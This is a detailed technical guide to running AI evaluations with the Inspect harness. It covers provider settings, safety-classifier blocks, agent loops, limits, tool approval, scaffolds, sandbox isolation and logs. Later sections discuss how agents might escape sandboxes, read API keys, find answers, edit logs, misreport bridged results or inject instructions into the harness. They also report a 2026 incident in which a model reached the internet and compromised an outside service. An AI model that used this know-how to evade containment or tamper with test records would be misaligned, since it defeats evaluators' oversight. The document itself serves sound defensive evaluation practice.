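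Such lists are hard to keep current. The UK AI Security Institute's *Options* guide still says that Anthropic accepts `top_k`, which limits how many candidate tokens the model can choose from, but the provider guide says that Anthropic's API has rejected `top_k` since the version dated 21 October 2026.

That version also rejects the temperature setting, as do OpenAI's models while they are reasoning. In these cases Inspect drops the setting, logs a warning and continues. So if a tester compares Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and a local Llama model with `--temperature 0`, only the Llama model uses that temperature. Even among models that accept the setting, the same temperature may not suit every one. A 2024 version of the UK AI Security Institute's guide showed how to give GPT and Gemini models a temperature of 0.9 and Claude models 0.8 within the same task.

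Reasoning effort probably matters more for current models. Inspect offers one scale from `none` to `max` and converts it to whatever each company accepts. This table shows the effort that six models actually use:

| Model | No setting | `none` | `low` | `medium` | `max` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | Error | Low | Medium | Max |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Max |
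| Gemini 4 Argon | Medium | Off | Low | Medium | High |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | High | Off | High | High | Max |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Off | Off | High | High | High |
| Kimi K3 | Max | Max | Max | Max | Max |

A tester who requests `low` for all six models gets low effort from only three. Omitting the setting is no fairer, because Mistral's model then doesn't reason, while Kimi K3 reasons at its maximum effort.

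The labels don't represent a fixed amount of work either. For Gemini 2.5 and some older Claude models, Inspect converts `high` into a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, but newer models set the amount themselves. GPT-5.6 may use none on an easy question, even at high effort. When the company reports the number of reasoning tokens, Inspect records it, which gives a better measure of how much reasoning the model did than the label.

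In a long conversation, models also differ in how much of their earlier reasoning they receive. The `reasoning_history` setting can include all of it, only the latest part or none. Its default, `auto`, follows the recommendation for each provider. One model's input might therefore include its reasons for choosing a command three turns earlier, while another model has to work them out again. Using `all` for every model wouldn't necessarily be fairer, since some developers may have trained their models to work without earlier reasoning.

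DeepSeek retired `deepseek-v4-flash` on 10 September 2026, and requests with that name now go to the newer V4.1 Flash. A tester who repeated an August run in October with the same command would therefore have tested a different model. OpenRouter may also spread requests for one model across several hosting companies unless the tester selects one.

### When a provider blocks the request

Some companies run safety classifiers, separate programs that can block a request or reply. Such blocking is a particular problem for safety testing, because questions about hacking or biology are the most likely to trigger the classifiers.

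Providers report blocks in different ways. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* page describes a response that succeeds at the network level but has the stop reason `refusal`. Meta has three signals, one of which is a network error. Inspect converts all of these to the stop reason `content_filter`. If a Meta model itself writes "I can't help with that", the refusal arrives as an ordinary reply that Inspect can't convert, so a scorer has to recognise it from the text.

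By default, Inspect scores a blocked sample like any other, and the sample usually gets zero. Suppose a classifier blocks 20 of 100 hacking exercises and the model solves 60 of the other 80. Inspect would report 60%, although the model solved 75% of the exercises it was allowed to attempt. The 60% figure may fairly describe the product with its safeguards, but it understates what the model could do without them. Neither figure shows how the model would have done on the 20 blocked exercises.

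The UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* guide describes two other ways to handle blocked samples. With `--fail-on-refusal`, Inspect records a blocked sample as an error instead of a wrong answer. Used alone, the option stops the whole run at the first refusal, so most testers would combine it with `--no-fail-on-error`.

The other option, `--fallback-models`, works only with Anthropic's own API. If a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic can pass it to Claude Opus 4.8. If that model solves eight of the 20 blocked exercises, the total rises to 68%, but this score combines the results of two models. Inspect logs each switch, so an analyst can separate them. When another model answers, Anthropic doesn't report which type of content triggered the block.

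Inspect turns off Google's adjustable content filters by default, while Anthropic's classifiers stay on. This is sensible for measuring what Gemini can do, but it makes refusal rates hard to compare, since Claude may have more requests blocked only because of its classifiers.

### What a tester still has to fix

Inspect's common interface removes one important source of error by letting testers use the same questions, solver and scorer for every model. The companies' services still differ, so a tester who relies on the default settings may be comparing a model reasoning at maximum effort with one that isn't reasoning.

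Testers should run a few samples on each model and compare the saved requests before starting the expensive full run. This would reveal a dropped temperature setting or a changed effort level. The full run should use an exact model version and a fixed host where possible, and the report should give the number of blocked samples separately from the score.

There is no single correct setting for reasoning effort. One reasonable approach is to run each model at several levels and report its score alongside the tokens or money it used. Inspect's `--model-spec` option makes this easy, since it can run one model several times with different settings:

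```bash
inspect eval algebra.py \
  --model-spec '{reasoning_effort: low, model: anthropic/claude-opus-5-5}' \
  --model-spec '{reasoning_effort: max, model: anthropic/claude-opus-5-5}'
```

The tester must not also add `--reasoning-effort` to the command, because it would override both values and produce two identical runs.

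## How tools and agents are supported

A tool is a function that the harness can run for a model. The model only generates text, so it calls a tool by generating a request in a fixed format.

### One tool call from start to finish

Some capture-the-flag exercises disguise text by moving every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. An evaluator could give the model this tool for undoing it, where `move()` is a helper that shifts one letter:

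```python
@tool
def shift_letters():
    async def execute(text: str, places: int):
        """Move each letter forward in the alphabet.

        Args:
            text: The text to change.
            places: How far to move each letter.
        """
        return "".join(move(c, places) for c in text)
    return execute
```

The UK AI Security Institute's *Custom Tools* guide explains how a model uses such a function:

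1. Inspect builds a description of the tool from the function's name, its type annotations (`str` for text, `int` for a whole number) and the comment. It sends this description to the model with the conversation.
2. The model replies with a structured request to run `shift_letters` on the text "synt" with 13 places.
3. Inspect checks the arguments and runs the function.
4. Inspect adds the result, "flag", to the conversation as a tool message and calls the model again.

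Inspect requires the annotations and descriptions because they show the model what the tool does and what to pass to it. They are in effect part of the prompt, so rewording them can change a score.

If a command times out, lacks permission to open a file or prints more than 10 MiB, Inspect reports the error to the model, which can try something else. If Inspect loses its connection to the container, it records the sample as an error rather than a wrong answer. Inspect also shortens long results to 16 KB by default, so a model that prints a large file sees only part of it.

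### The `react()` loop and the hidden flag

Inspect's main built-in agent, `react()`, repeats this cycle until the model submits an answer. Its name comes from ReAct, a method from 2023 in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* uses it for a capture-the-flag task much like this one:

```python
@task
def ctf(attempts=3, message_limit=30):
    return Task(
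        dataset=json_dataset("challenges.json"),
        solver=react(
            prompt=FLAG_PROMPT,
            tools=[bash(), python()],
            attempts=attempts,
        ),
        scorer=includes(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=message_limit,
    )
```

`FLAG_PROMPT` tells the model to explore the system and find a flag of the form `picoCTF{...}`. The `bash()` tool runs shell commands and `python()` runs Python code, both inside the container. `react()` adds a `submit()` tool and instructions telling the model to reason before acting and to call `submit()` when it has an answer.

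A short, made-up attempt could go like this:

| Message | Source | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | System prompt | The instructions |
| 2 | Sample | "The flag is in `notes.txt`." |
| 3 | Model | Calls `bash` with `cat notes.txt` |
| 4 | Tool | `cvpbPGS{ebg_vf_sha}` |
| 5 | Model | Calls `python` to move each letter 13 places |
| 6 | Tool | `picoCTF{rot_is_fun}` |
| 7 | Model | Calls `submit` with the decoded flag |

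The `includes()` scorer then checks whether the submission contains the target. If the model had submitted the text from message 4, the scorer would have marked it wrong, and `react()` would have let the model continue because this task allows three submissions instead of the default one.

The result therefore shows whether the model succeeded within three submissions, with feedback after each wrong one. This differs from pass@3, which assumes three separate attempts. Extra submissions help very little with guessing a flag, but on the four-option algebra question, a model that guessed a different option each time would have a 75% chance of passing. `includes()` is also lenient here, since a model could pass by submitting the whole contents of a file that contains the flag.

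The 30-message limit allows 14 model replies if each makes one tool call. The conversation starts with two messages, and each reply and its tool result add two more. A model that makes several calls in one reply gets fewer replies overall, because every result is a separate message.

Models sometimes write that they are about to use a tool and then don't call it. Many agent loops would stop there. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *ReAct Agent* guide, `react()` instead sends a message asking the model to continue or submit. If the conversation exceeds the model's context window, the agent stops by default, but an evaluator can have Inspect summarise or remove older material.

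These details can affect results. In April 2026, the maintainers of a set of hacking exercises from Google DeepMind replaced Inspect's older `basic_agent()` with `react()`. According to the changelog on the UK AI Security Institute's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* page, the new one-sentence reminder to call `submit()` may lead models to submit earlier. The old agent could also get stuck repeating a request that a provider's filter had blocked, until it reached the message limit.

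The institute recommends `react()` as the baseline for judging more complex agents, and says that hand-tuning an agent to beat it across varied tasks is surprisingly hard. The guide gives no figures to support this claim.

### When to stop an agent

An agent that is stuck can go on spending money indefinitely. The UK AI Security Institute's *Setting Limits* guide describes six limits for a sample:

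| Limit | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| `message_limit` | All messages in a conversation |
| `turn_limit` | Model replies |
| `token_limit` | Tokens the model reads and writes |
| `time_limit` | Clock time |
| `working_limit` | Clock time minus waiting, for example for a busy API |
| `cost_limit` | Dollars, using prices that the evaluator supplies |

A sample that reaches a limit is still scored, nearly always as "incorrect". Under a tight limit, scores therefore depend on how efficiently a model works as well as whether it can do the task.

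The default token limit can be stricter than it looks, because the model rereads the conversation on every turn. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens. The first turn uses 2,000, the second 4,000, and so on, for a total after n turns of

2,000 × n(n + 1) / 2

After 22 turns the total is 506,000 tokens, so a limit of 500,000 would stop the agent even though the conversation is only 44,000 tokens long. An evaluator can count only the tokens the model writes, or give the tokens it reads a lower weight.

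Testers choose very different limits for similar exercises. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *InterCode* page, the full version of the tutorial's task allows 50 messages by default, which gives the model up to 24 replies instead of 14. The agent in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* could use 2.5 million tokens and submit any number of flags, and it had tools for taking compiled programs apart. Success rates under such different conditions are not comparable.

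Limits are also easy to code incorrectly. In the Google DeepMind exercises, the number meant to limit messages instead set how many flags the model could submit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* page describes the same kind of mistake with a limit on turns. The maintainers fixed both errors on 1 May 2026.

### Approving tool calls

If `--approval human` is added to the command, a person must approve each tool call before Inspect runs it. This would be far too slow for a large test, since an experiment with 6,390 attempts and ten tool calls per attempt would need 63,900 decisions.

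A policy can send only some calls to a person. The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* guide explains how to approve some tools automatically and write custom approvers for others. For example, an approver could accept `ls` and `cat`, which list and display files, and send all other commands to a person. An approver has five choices:

- approve the call
- modify its arguments
- reject it and tell the model why
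- escalate it to the next approver
- terminate the sample.

Rejecting a tool call changes the test, because the model receives the explanation and may try another approach. Evaluators comparing two models should use the same approval policy for both, preferably one that doesn't depend on a particular person's judgment. Time spent waiting for a decision counts towards the time limit but not the working limit, so a slow reviewer can make a model fail.

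### Agents that use other agents

Inspect has three basic ways to combine agents. Suppose one agent is working on a capture-the-flag exercise and another specialises in compiled programs. With `handoff()`, the first agent can pass the conversation to the specialist, which receives the history and adds its own messages. With `as_tool()`, the specialist receives only a short request and returns only its final message. With `run()`, the evaluator's code controls when each agent runs, which suits a fixed sequence such as planning, searching and writing.

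An evaluator can give the specialist its own limit. If the specialist reaches that limit during a handoff or a tool call, Inspect notifies the first agent, which can continue alone.

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect_ai.agent* reference lists `deepagent()`, a later addition to Inspect that provides a ready-made agent with sub-agents, memory and planning. The institute's *Multi Agent* guide says such designs often do no better than a plain `react()` agent, and advises evaluators to improve the task, tools and prompts first.

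### Running Claude Code or Codex CLI inside Inspect

Many people use models through finished products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, which are coding agents with their own prompts, tools and loops. A separate package, Meridian Labs' *Inspect SWE*, makes them available as Inspect solvers. One option replaces the agent in the capture-the-flag task:

```bash
inspect eval ctf.py --solver inspect_swe/claude_code \
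  --model openai/gpt-6-luna
```

Inspect can run an OpenAI model inside Claude Code, Anthropic's agent. Claude Code normally sends its requests to Anthropic, but Inspect installs it in a container and directs its requests to a server there, on port 13131 by default. The server passes each request to Inspect, which calls the tested model, logs the exchange and returns the reply in the format Claude Code expects. The UK AI Security Institute's *Agent Bridge* guide calls this a sandbox bridge.

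The new solver, `claude_code()`, replaces everything inside `react()`, including the prompt, the tools and the three attempts. The dataset, scorer, container and message limit stay the same because they belong to the task. If an evaluator compares scores from the two versions, the difference may come from the loss of two attempts. `claude_code()` has options for a system prompt and the number of attempts, so the evaluator can restore both settings.

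The bridged agent also differs from the product. By default, Inspect ignores the agent's temperature and reasoning effort settings, since the agent's developer chose them for a different model. Claude Code makes some background calls to a smaller model, and Inspect sends these to the tested model too. Evaluators can change both defaults. Unless they specify a version of the agent, `codex_cli()` downloads the current stable release, according to Meridian Labs' *Codex CLI* page, so a test repeated a month later could use a different agent.

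Web search runs on the model provider's servers, so an agent can search the web even from a container with no network access. The bridge blocks web search by default, but most agents in the Inspect SWE package turn it on. In a public hacking exercise, the agent could then find a published solution. Claude Code's `disallowed_tools` option can turn web search off.

Inspect records less of what a bridged agent does. It logs every model call, but a bridged agent such as Claude Code runs its own commands, and Inspect gets the results only from the agent's next request, where the agent could misreport them. The institute recommends a native agent such as `react()` when testers need a reliable record of a model that might tamper with evidence. Approval policies still work with bridged agents because Inspect checks the tool calls in a model's reply before passing the reply to the agent.

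An older kind of bridge runs agents written in Python in the same process as Inspect. These agents can reach the tester's own files and network, so the institute advises against using this bridge with a model that may try to get around controls.

Bridges are still changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for 31 October 2026 includes a fix for a bug where a limit meant for one bridged agent ended the whole sample.

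### The same exercise in the older harnesses

lm-eval, HELM and OpenAI Evals could all check whether an answer contains a flag. None of their standard test formats describes the steps that lead to it.

A plain lm-eval file can't express the exercise, but a programmer could write a custom model class whose text method runs a whole agent and returns only the flag. HELM would need a similar workaround, because it prepares its requests in advance and an agent's second command usually depends on the result of the first. HELM is in maintenance mode, so this is unlikely to change.

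OpenAI Evals comes closest, since a completion function or a solver can contain an agent with tools. The test's author would still have to write or import the agent's loop, tools and limits, and connect them to a container.

With any of these workarounds, the harness sends one prompt and receives one answer, even if the agent ran 14 commands in between. The agent's own program would have to record those commands and count the tokens.

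Inspect avoids this because its solvers could always call a model repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute's earlier guide, *Agent Basics*, describes an agent as "merely a solver that includes tool use". The difference has influenced at least one large outside project. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used OpenCompass, another harness, to test knowledge, mathematics and coding, and called Inspect particularly suitable for agentic tests.

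### What an agent's score measures

Evaluators call the code around a model its scaffold. This includes the prompts, the tools and the loop, so `react()` and Claude Code are different scaffolds. An agent's score depends on the model and the scaffold, and recent studies reach different conclusions about how much the scaffold matters.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports the largest controlled comparison cited here, in which three open-weight models attempted 642 programming tasks in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, has only a bash tool and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and don't limit how long commands run. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for differences between models and 0.3% for differences between scaffolds.

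The last figure understates how much scaffolds matter. If a model solves 50% of tasks in one scaffold and 56% in another, the choice of scaffold explains less than 0.4% of the total variance, because each run either succeeds or fails and results vary a lot within each scaffold. A six-point difference can still change a ranking. One of the three models, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in Pi than in the other two scaffolds.

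The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, so it might have scored much worse in mini-swe-agent with a limit of two million tokens per task. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found larger differences on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests. GPT-4o scored 0.667 in the best of four scaffolds and 0.400 in the worst. But each score comes from a single run of 15 tasks and has a standard error of about 0.12, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The "react" scaffold was the worst for all three tested models, but it is τ-bench's own version of the method, so this result is weak evidence about Inspect's `react()`.

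Public leaderboards show even larger gaps. On SWE-bench, another set of programming tasks, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found a median gap of 15.6 percentage points between the best and worst entries for each model that appeared with at least two scaffolds. The entries came from different teams at different times, and some teams probably tuned their systems more than others. Even repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points. The 15.6-point gap therefore probably overstates the effect of the scaffold.

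Differences between scaffolds can still exceed those between leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that six frontier models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in one standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5's score differed by 9.5 points between that scaffold and Claude Code. These figures also come from a public leaderboard.

Whether the scaffold changes the ranking of models depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings matched across scaffolds, where 1 means full agreement. Agreement was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, which tests agents on websites. The second figure's plausible range is wide, from 0.004 to 0.577. By contrast, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks in which model rankings stayed stable,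 although absolute scores were harder to predict.

For current models on programming tasks, a competent general-purpose scaffold seems to be enough for a rough ranking, but it is not enough to separate models a few points apart or to establish the most a model can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing each model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change. Inspect's `--solver` option makes this fairly easy to set up, but the evaluator still has to match the attempts, prompts and limits across scaffolds.

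### Harbor: agent tests as folders of files

Harbor is a newer framework for agent tests, made by the team behind the Terminal-Bench benchmark, according to *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026). A Harbor task is a folder instead of a Python function. *Inspect AI interface to Harbor tasks* describes the main files, which correspond roughly to parts of an Inspect task:

| In the Harbor folder | Purpose | In Inspect |
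| --- | --- | --- |
| `instruction.md` | Tells the agent what to do | The sample's `input` |
| `environment/` | Defines the container | The sample's `sandbox` |
| `tests/test.sh` | Checks the work and writes a reward | A scorer |
| `solve.sh` (optional) | Solves the task, to show that it is possible | A special solver that runs the script |

For each attempt, Harbor starts a new container, runs the agent and then runs the test script. In a Harbor version of the capture-the-flag exercise, `instruction.md` could tell the agent to write the flag to a file, and the script could check it like this:

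```bash
if grep -qF 'picoCTF{rot_is_fun}' /app/answer.txt; then
  echo 1 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
else
  echo 0 > /logs/verifier/reward.txt
fi
```

Harbor checks an agent's work with a script that can inspect anything the agent changed in the container, and the task author doesn't need to know a Python framework to write it. This works well for programming tasks, where the best check is often to run the finished program. An Inspect scorer can do the same, but the author has to write Python to start the check. Harbor's script runs only after the agent finishes, so the basic format has no equivalent of `react()`'s three attempts with feedback.

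Harbor has its own agent, Terminus-2, and can install others, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, in the container. *TerminalWorld* (2026) reports that some outside agents failed to install on incompatible containers, while Terminus-2 needed only a working bash shell. The paper counts these installation failures separately from tasks the agent attempted and failed.

Other faults are harder to notice. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) describes a bug in which the shell could stop reading input when Terminus-2 pasted more than about 24,000 characters into the terminal. The agent would then keep checking a screen that never changed. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Pi and OpenCode made agents use a different version of the program Node from the grader's, which crashed the grader in 13 trials. Without the records of these runs, a tester could easily have blamed the models.

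An adapter from Meridian Labs lets Inspect users run Harbor tests without rewriting them. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Harbor* page gives this example:

```bash
inspect eval inspect_harbor/terminal_bench_sample --model openai/gpt-5
```

Inspect downloads the tasks and turns each into a sample. By default it uses its ReAct agent instead of Terminus-2, so a model's score may differ from its score on the same tasks in Harbor. Anyone publishing a result should therefore name the agent and its version as well as the benchmark.

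## How model-written code is isolated

When the model in the capture-the-flag exercise calls `bash` with `cat notes.txt`, some computer has to run that command. If it runs on the tester's laptop, the next command could delete the tester's files or read saved passwords. The tester can't check the commands beforehand, because the model generates each one after it receives the result of the last.

Evaluators therefore run such commands in a sandbox. In August 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released a toolkit of three sandbox plugins for Inspect, based on Docker Compose, Kubernetes and Proxmox, with a protocol for choosing between them. The institute had found existing products too limited. Some, for example, could run Python securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or a file system.

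UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes accidental damage to infrastructure as the main concern at the time, but the institute was also running more tests of whether an agent can deliberately escape from a sandbox.

### Inspect stays outside the sandbox

Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox, where it calls the model, runs the solver and scorer, and writes the log. When a tool needs to run a command, its code sends a request into the sandbox:

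```python
result = await sandbox().exec(["cat", "notes.txt"], timeout=30)
```

The result contains the command's output and shows whether the command succeeded.

Inspect makes the model calls from outside the sandbox, so the sandbox doesn't need an API key and can run without a network connection, even when the model runs in a company's data centre. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests frontier models, runs Inspect on its own platform, Hawk. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* treats the Inspect process as trusted and the sandbox as untrusted, and keeps both the key and the model server's address out of the sandbox. The target answers and the log also stay outside, unless a task copies them in. An agent with full control of its container therefore can't open a file there to find the answer or edit its own transcript.

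UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that even when a task sets `sandbox="docker"`, its tool code still runs in the Inspect process, and only the work that code requests through `sandbox()` runs in the container. The `shift_letters` tool, for example, runs on the tester's machine, which is harmless because it only moves letters. But if a custom tool passed the model's text directly to Python's own `exec()` function, that text would run as code on the tester's machine with the tester's permissions.

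### One sample from start to finish

A sandbox type is a Python class with a fixed set of methods. Some manage the containers, and the others run commands and handle files. In the capture-the-flag exercise, Inspect uses them in this order:

| Stage | What happens | Methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run | Docker builds or downloads the image, the template for the containers | `task_init()` |
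| The sample starts | Docker creates a new container | `sample_init()` |
| Preparation | Inspect copies in `notes.txt` and runs the setup script, if there is one | `write_file()`, `exec()` |
| The model works | Inspect runs the commands that the model requests | `exec()` |
| Scoring | The scorer checks the answer or the state of the container | `exec()`, `read_file()` |
| The sample ends | Docker removes the container | `sample_cleanup()` |
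| After the run | Inspect removes anything left over, for example after an interruption | `task_cleanup()` |

Every sample gets its own container, even if the task defines only one sandbox. A model that deletes files in one sample therefore can't affect the next.

The container still exists when scoring begins, so in a programming test the scorer could run the model's `solution.py` there and check the output. The `includes()` scorer only reads the submitted flag, so it doesn't use the container. An evaluator who wants to inspect the container afterwards can add `--no-sandbox-cleanup`, which keeps it until someone removes it.

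All sandbox types have the same methods, so a tool such as `bash()` can work in a Docker container or a virtual machine without any changes. Inspect comes with two sandbox types, and its documentation lists six more in separate packages. Anyone can add another by writing a class for it and registering it in a Python package, much as they would add a model provider.

The interface also has to distinguish a model's mistakes from faults in the sandbox. If `solution.py` hasn't finished after 30 seconds, the program may contain an endless loop, or Docker may have stopped responding. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* describes an error field, `reason`, that separates these cases, so a scorer can mark the endless loop wrong and record the Docker failure as an error. Before this field existed, such scorers counted every timeout as a wrong answer. If an overloaded server caused timeouts in five of 100 correct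 programs, the model's score would have dropped by five points. This can still happen with sandbox types that don't use the field.

Very long output can also lead to wrong scores. Inspect's guide to custom tools lists output above 10 MiB as an error, but the built-in sandboxes instead drop the beginning without warning and keep the last part. UK AISI recommends writing long output to a file and reading that instead, because `read_file()` raises an error if the file exceeds 100 MB.

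### Local, Docker, Kubernetes and Proxmox

Docker runs containers on one machine, while Kubernetes runs them across a cluster of machines. Proxmox runs virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The fourth option, `local`, provides no isolation.

| Option | Isolation | Scale | Main costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `local` | None | One machine | None |
| Docker | A container that shares the host's kernel | One machine | Installing and updating Docker |
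| Kubernetes | A container, with a stronger boundary if the tester requests one | Many machines | A cluster and people to run it |
| Proxmox | A separate virtual machine | Limited by the Proxmox servers | Servers, more memory per sample, and preparing the virtual machines |

The `local` option runs commands in the same file system as Inspect. UK AISI advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

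Users usually start with Docker. By default, Inspect runs up to two Docker sandboxes for each processor, so a machine with eight processors can run 16 at a time. At ten minutes per attempt, the experiment with 6,390 hacking attempts would take about 67 hours on that machine. A cluster that could run 320 sandboxes at once would finish in under three and a half hours, but the sandboxes would need 160 GB of memory at half a gigabyte each.

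Kubernetes makes this scale possible and can start and stop containers as demand changes, but it takes more work to set up. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* explains that the institute designed the plugin for its own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it. Testers who don't want to run a cluster can rent sandboxes from the cloud companies Modal or Daytona. With Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* package, Inspect runs on the tester's machine while each sample gets a new sandbox in the cloud.

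The strength of the isolation depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to memory, disks and other hardware. Containers normally share the host's kernel, and Anthropic warns that a flaw in it could theoretically let code escape the container. For stronger isolation, Anthropic recommends a separate virtual machine or gVisor. According to Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* page, gVisor intercepts a program's requests to the kernel and handles them itself, so the container never directly accesses the host's kernel.

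Choosing Kubernetes doesn't guarantee this protection. The plugin runs its default container with gVisor. But if a task's author defines the container without naming a runtime (the program that runs it), the container normally runs without gVisor under METR's standard setting. METR advises testers to check the final settings instead of assuming that gVisor is on.

Inspect checks that the installed version of Docker has the features it needs, but not whether it has the latest security updates. Giving the model an ordinary user account in the container isn't enough to isolate it, because a capable model may be able to gain administrator rights there. By default, Inspect blocks one dangerous setting that would let the container write to a folder on the host. With that access, an agent could change the sandbox settings for later samples. The check covers only shared folders, so other settings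 in the same configuration file can still expose the host.

A test can move from Docker to Kubernetes fairly easily because both accept the same kinds of configuration file. The Proxmox plugin doesn't accept these files, so users have to redefine the environment as virtual machines. This work is hard to justify for a simple capture-the-flag exercise but makes sense for a test in which the model tries to escape.

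### Tooling, host and network

AISI's protocol classifies isolation on three axes. Tooling isolation limits the tools a model has and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping its sandbox or damaging the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the model can reach, including the internet.

The capture-the-flag exercise would come out differently on each axis:

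- **Tooling:** weak isolation, because `bash()` and `python()` let the model run almost any code. The exercise wouldn't work without them.
- **Host:** moderate isolation, because the model works in a Docker container that shares the host's kernel.
- **Network:** strong isolation if the container has no network connection. The flag is in a local file, so the model doesn't need one.

SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, doesn't need a sandbox because the model has no tools and can't run anything that would threaten the host or the network. An escape test would use the same tools as the flag exercise but should run in a virtual machine instead of a container.

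The axes are useful because a single label such as "sandboxed" hides these differences. They also give the people responsible for a test something specific to agree on. UK AISI intends the senior owner and the technical lead to decide on safeguards case by case.

Network isolation is easy to lose by accident. If a task has no Docker Compose file (the file that describes a test's containers), Inspect creates one with networking turned off. A file supplied by the author replaces Inspect's, and Docker allows internet connections by default. Someone who writes the file only to give the container more memory could therefore put the agent online. On Hawk, the same file would leave the agent offline, because METR blocks internet access unless the tester asks for it. METR's default seems safer, since forgetting a line would make a download fail rather than give the agent unsupervised internet access.

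In 2026, a configuration mistake during testing by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and compromise an outside service, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

Some tests need limited internet access, for example to install Python packages. A tester can allow only the sites that host those packages, which is much safer than allowing access to the whole internet. But METR notes that an agent may still be able to send data to an allowed site.

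Turning off the container's network doesn't affect the Inspect process, so a custom tool that runs in that process could still download web pages. The evaluator therefore has to review the tools as well as the container's settings.

### Putting the agent and harness in one container

A tester could instead put everything in one container, including the agent's loop, the code that calls the model and the scoring script. This setup is easier to move between machines, and it suits finished products such as Claude Code, which are designed to run on the same computer as the files they edit.

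The drawback is that the model's commands then run in the same container as the harness. The container needs a connection to the model's API and usually a key. Unless the author sets up separate permissions, the agent may be able to read that key, find the expected answers or change the log. The container would still protect the host, but it would do little to stop the agent from compromising the test result.

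Inspect's design makes it easier to hide material from the agent. On Hawk, for example, a task author can put reference solutions in a second container with no network connection. The agent can't reach that container, but Inspect can still run commands in it because it sends them through the Kubernetes control plane instead of the containers' network.

The sandbox bridge for Claude Code and Codex CLI is a compromise between the two designs, because the agent program runs in the container but Inspect keeps the provider's key outside it.

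### Programming tests in the older harnesses

The older harnesses also have to run code written by models, even though they were not built for agents. A programming test such as HumanEval asks the model for a short function and checks the function by running it.

lm-eval asks the user to accept the risk. EleutherAI's *CLI Reference* describes an option, `--confirm_run_unsafe_code`, with which users confirm that they understand the danger of tests that run arbitrary Python. The option is off by default. It doesn't change where the code runs, and the reference lists no option for a sandbox.

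Hugging Face takes a similar approach with `code_eval`, a metric that runs model-written Python and reports pass@k. Hugging Face warns that the code is very unlikely to be malicious but may still do damage because the model lacks skill or alignment, and it strongly encourages users to provide their own sandbox.

HELM runs model-written programs as part of its metrics. For a set of C++ exercises, Stanford CRFM describes a metric that compiles each program and runs its unit tests, with a default limit of ten seconds per test. The time limit stops endless loops but doesn't control which files the program opens. The metric's only other setting is the number of programs to check in parallel, so a user who wants a container has to run HELM itself inside one.

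The standard templates in OpenAI Evals don't run model-written code, and OpenAI published HumanEval with a separate harness. OpenAI disabled the line in that harness that executes the model's code, so users have to read a warning and enable it themselves. In the warning, OpenAI strongly advises against running the code outside a robust sandbox.

These warnings were reasonable for short programming exercises, where the model writes one function and the harness runs it after the model has finished, so the model never sees the result. An agent, however, can run dozens of commands and learn from each result. A tester could protect the host by running lm-eval or HELM inside a container, but the model's program would then share that container with the harness.

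### Attacks on Inspect itself

Inspect runs outside the sandbox but still receives data from it. Every command returns output, and scorers may read files that the agent wrote. Inspect processes this data in a Python program that also has access to the answers and the log.

UK AISI acknowledged in 2025 that sandboxed agents might in future try to reach Inspect's Python code through injection attacks, by returning data that Inspect would mistake for instructions. The institute was considering defences against this, and was also researching how to protect sandboxes from misaligned models that attack them.

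A tool with administrator access could give the agent a file that the agent doesn't have permission to open. Inspect's current file methods reduce this risk by letting a tool specify which user account to use when it reads a file, so that it opens only what the agent is allowed to read. Inspect doesn't choose this account automatically. If the tool's author leaves it out, the tool uses the container's default account, which may be the administrator.

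Testers can also limit what an attacker would gain by taking over Inspect. At METR, the Inspect process uses a short-lived access token and never holds the model provider's key. But it has an open internet connection because it must install packages and reach the model server.

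## How runs are recorded, viewed and resumed

Inspect writes its log outside the sandbox, so an agent that deletes every file in its container still leaves a record of doing so. Each task produces one log file, by default in a folder called `logs`. For the capture-the-flag exercise, the log contains every command the model ran and the final score.

### What a log contains

UK AISI's *Log Files* lists the fields, of which these matter most:

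| Field | Contents |
| --- | --- |
| `status` | Whether the run succeeded, failed or never finished |
| `eval` | The task, the model and the time of the run |
| `plan` | The solvers and settings such as temperature |
| `results` | Metrics such as accuracy |
| `stats` | The number of tokens each model used |
| `error` | The error that stopped the run, if there was one |
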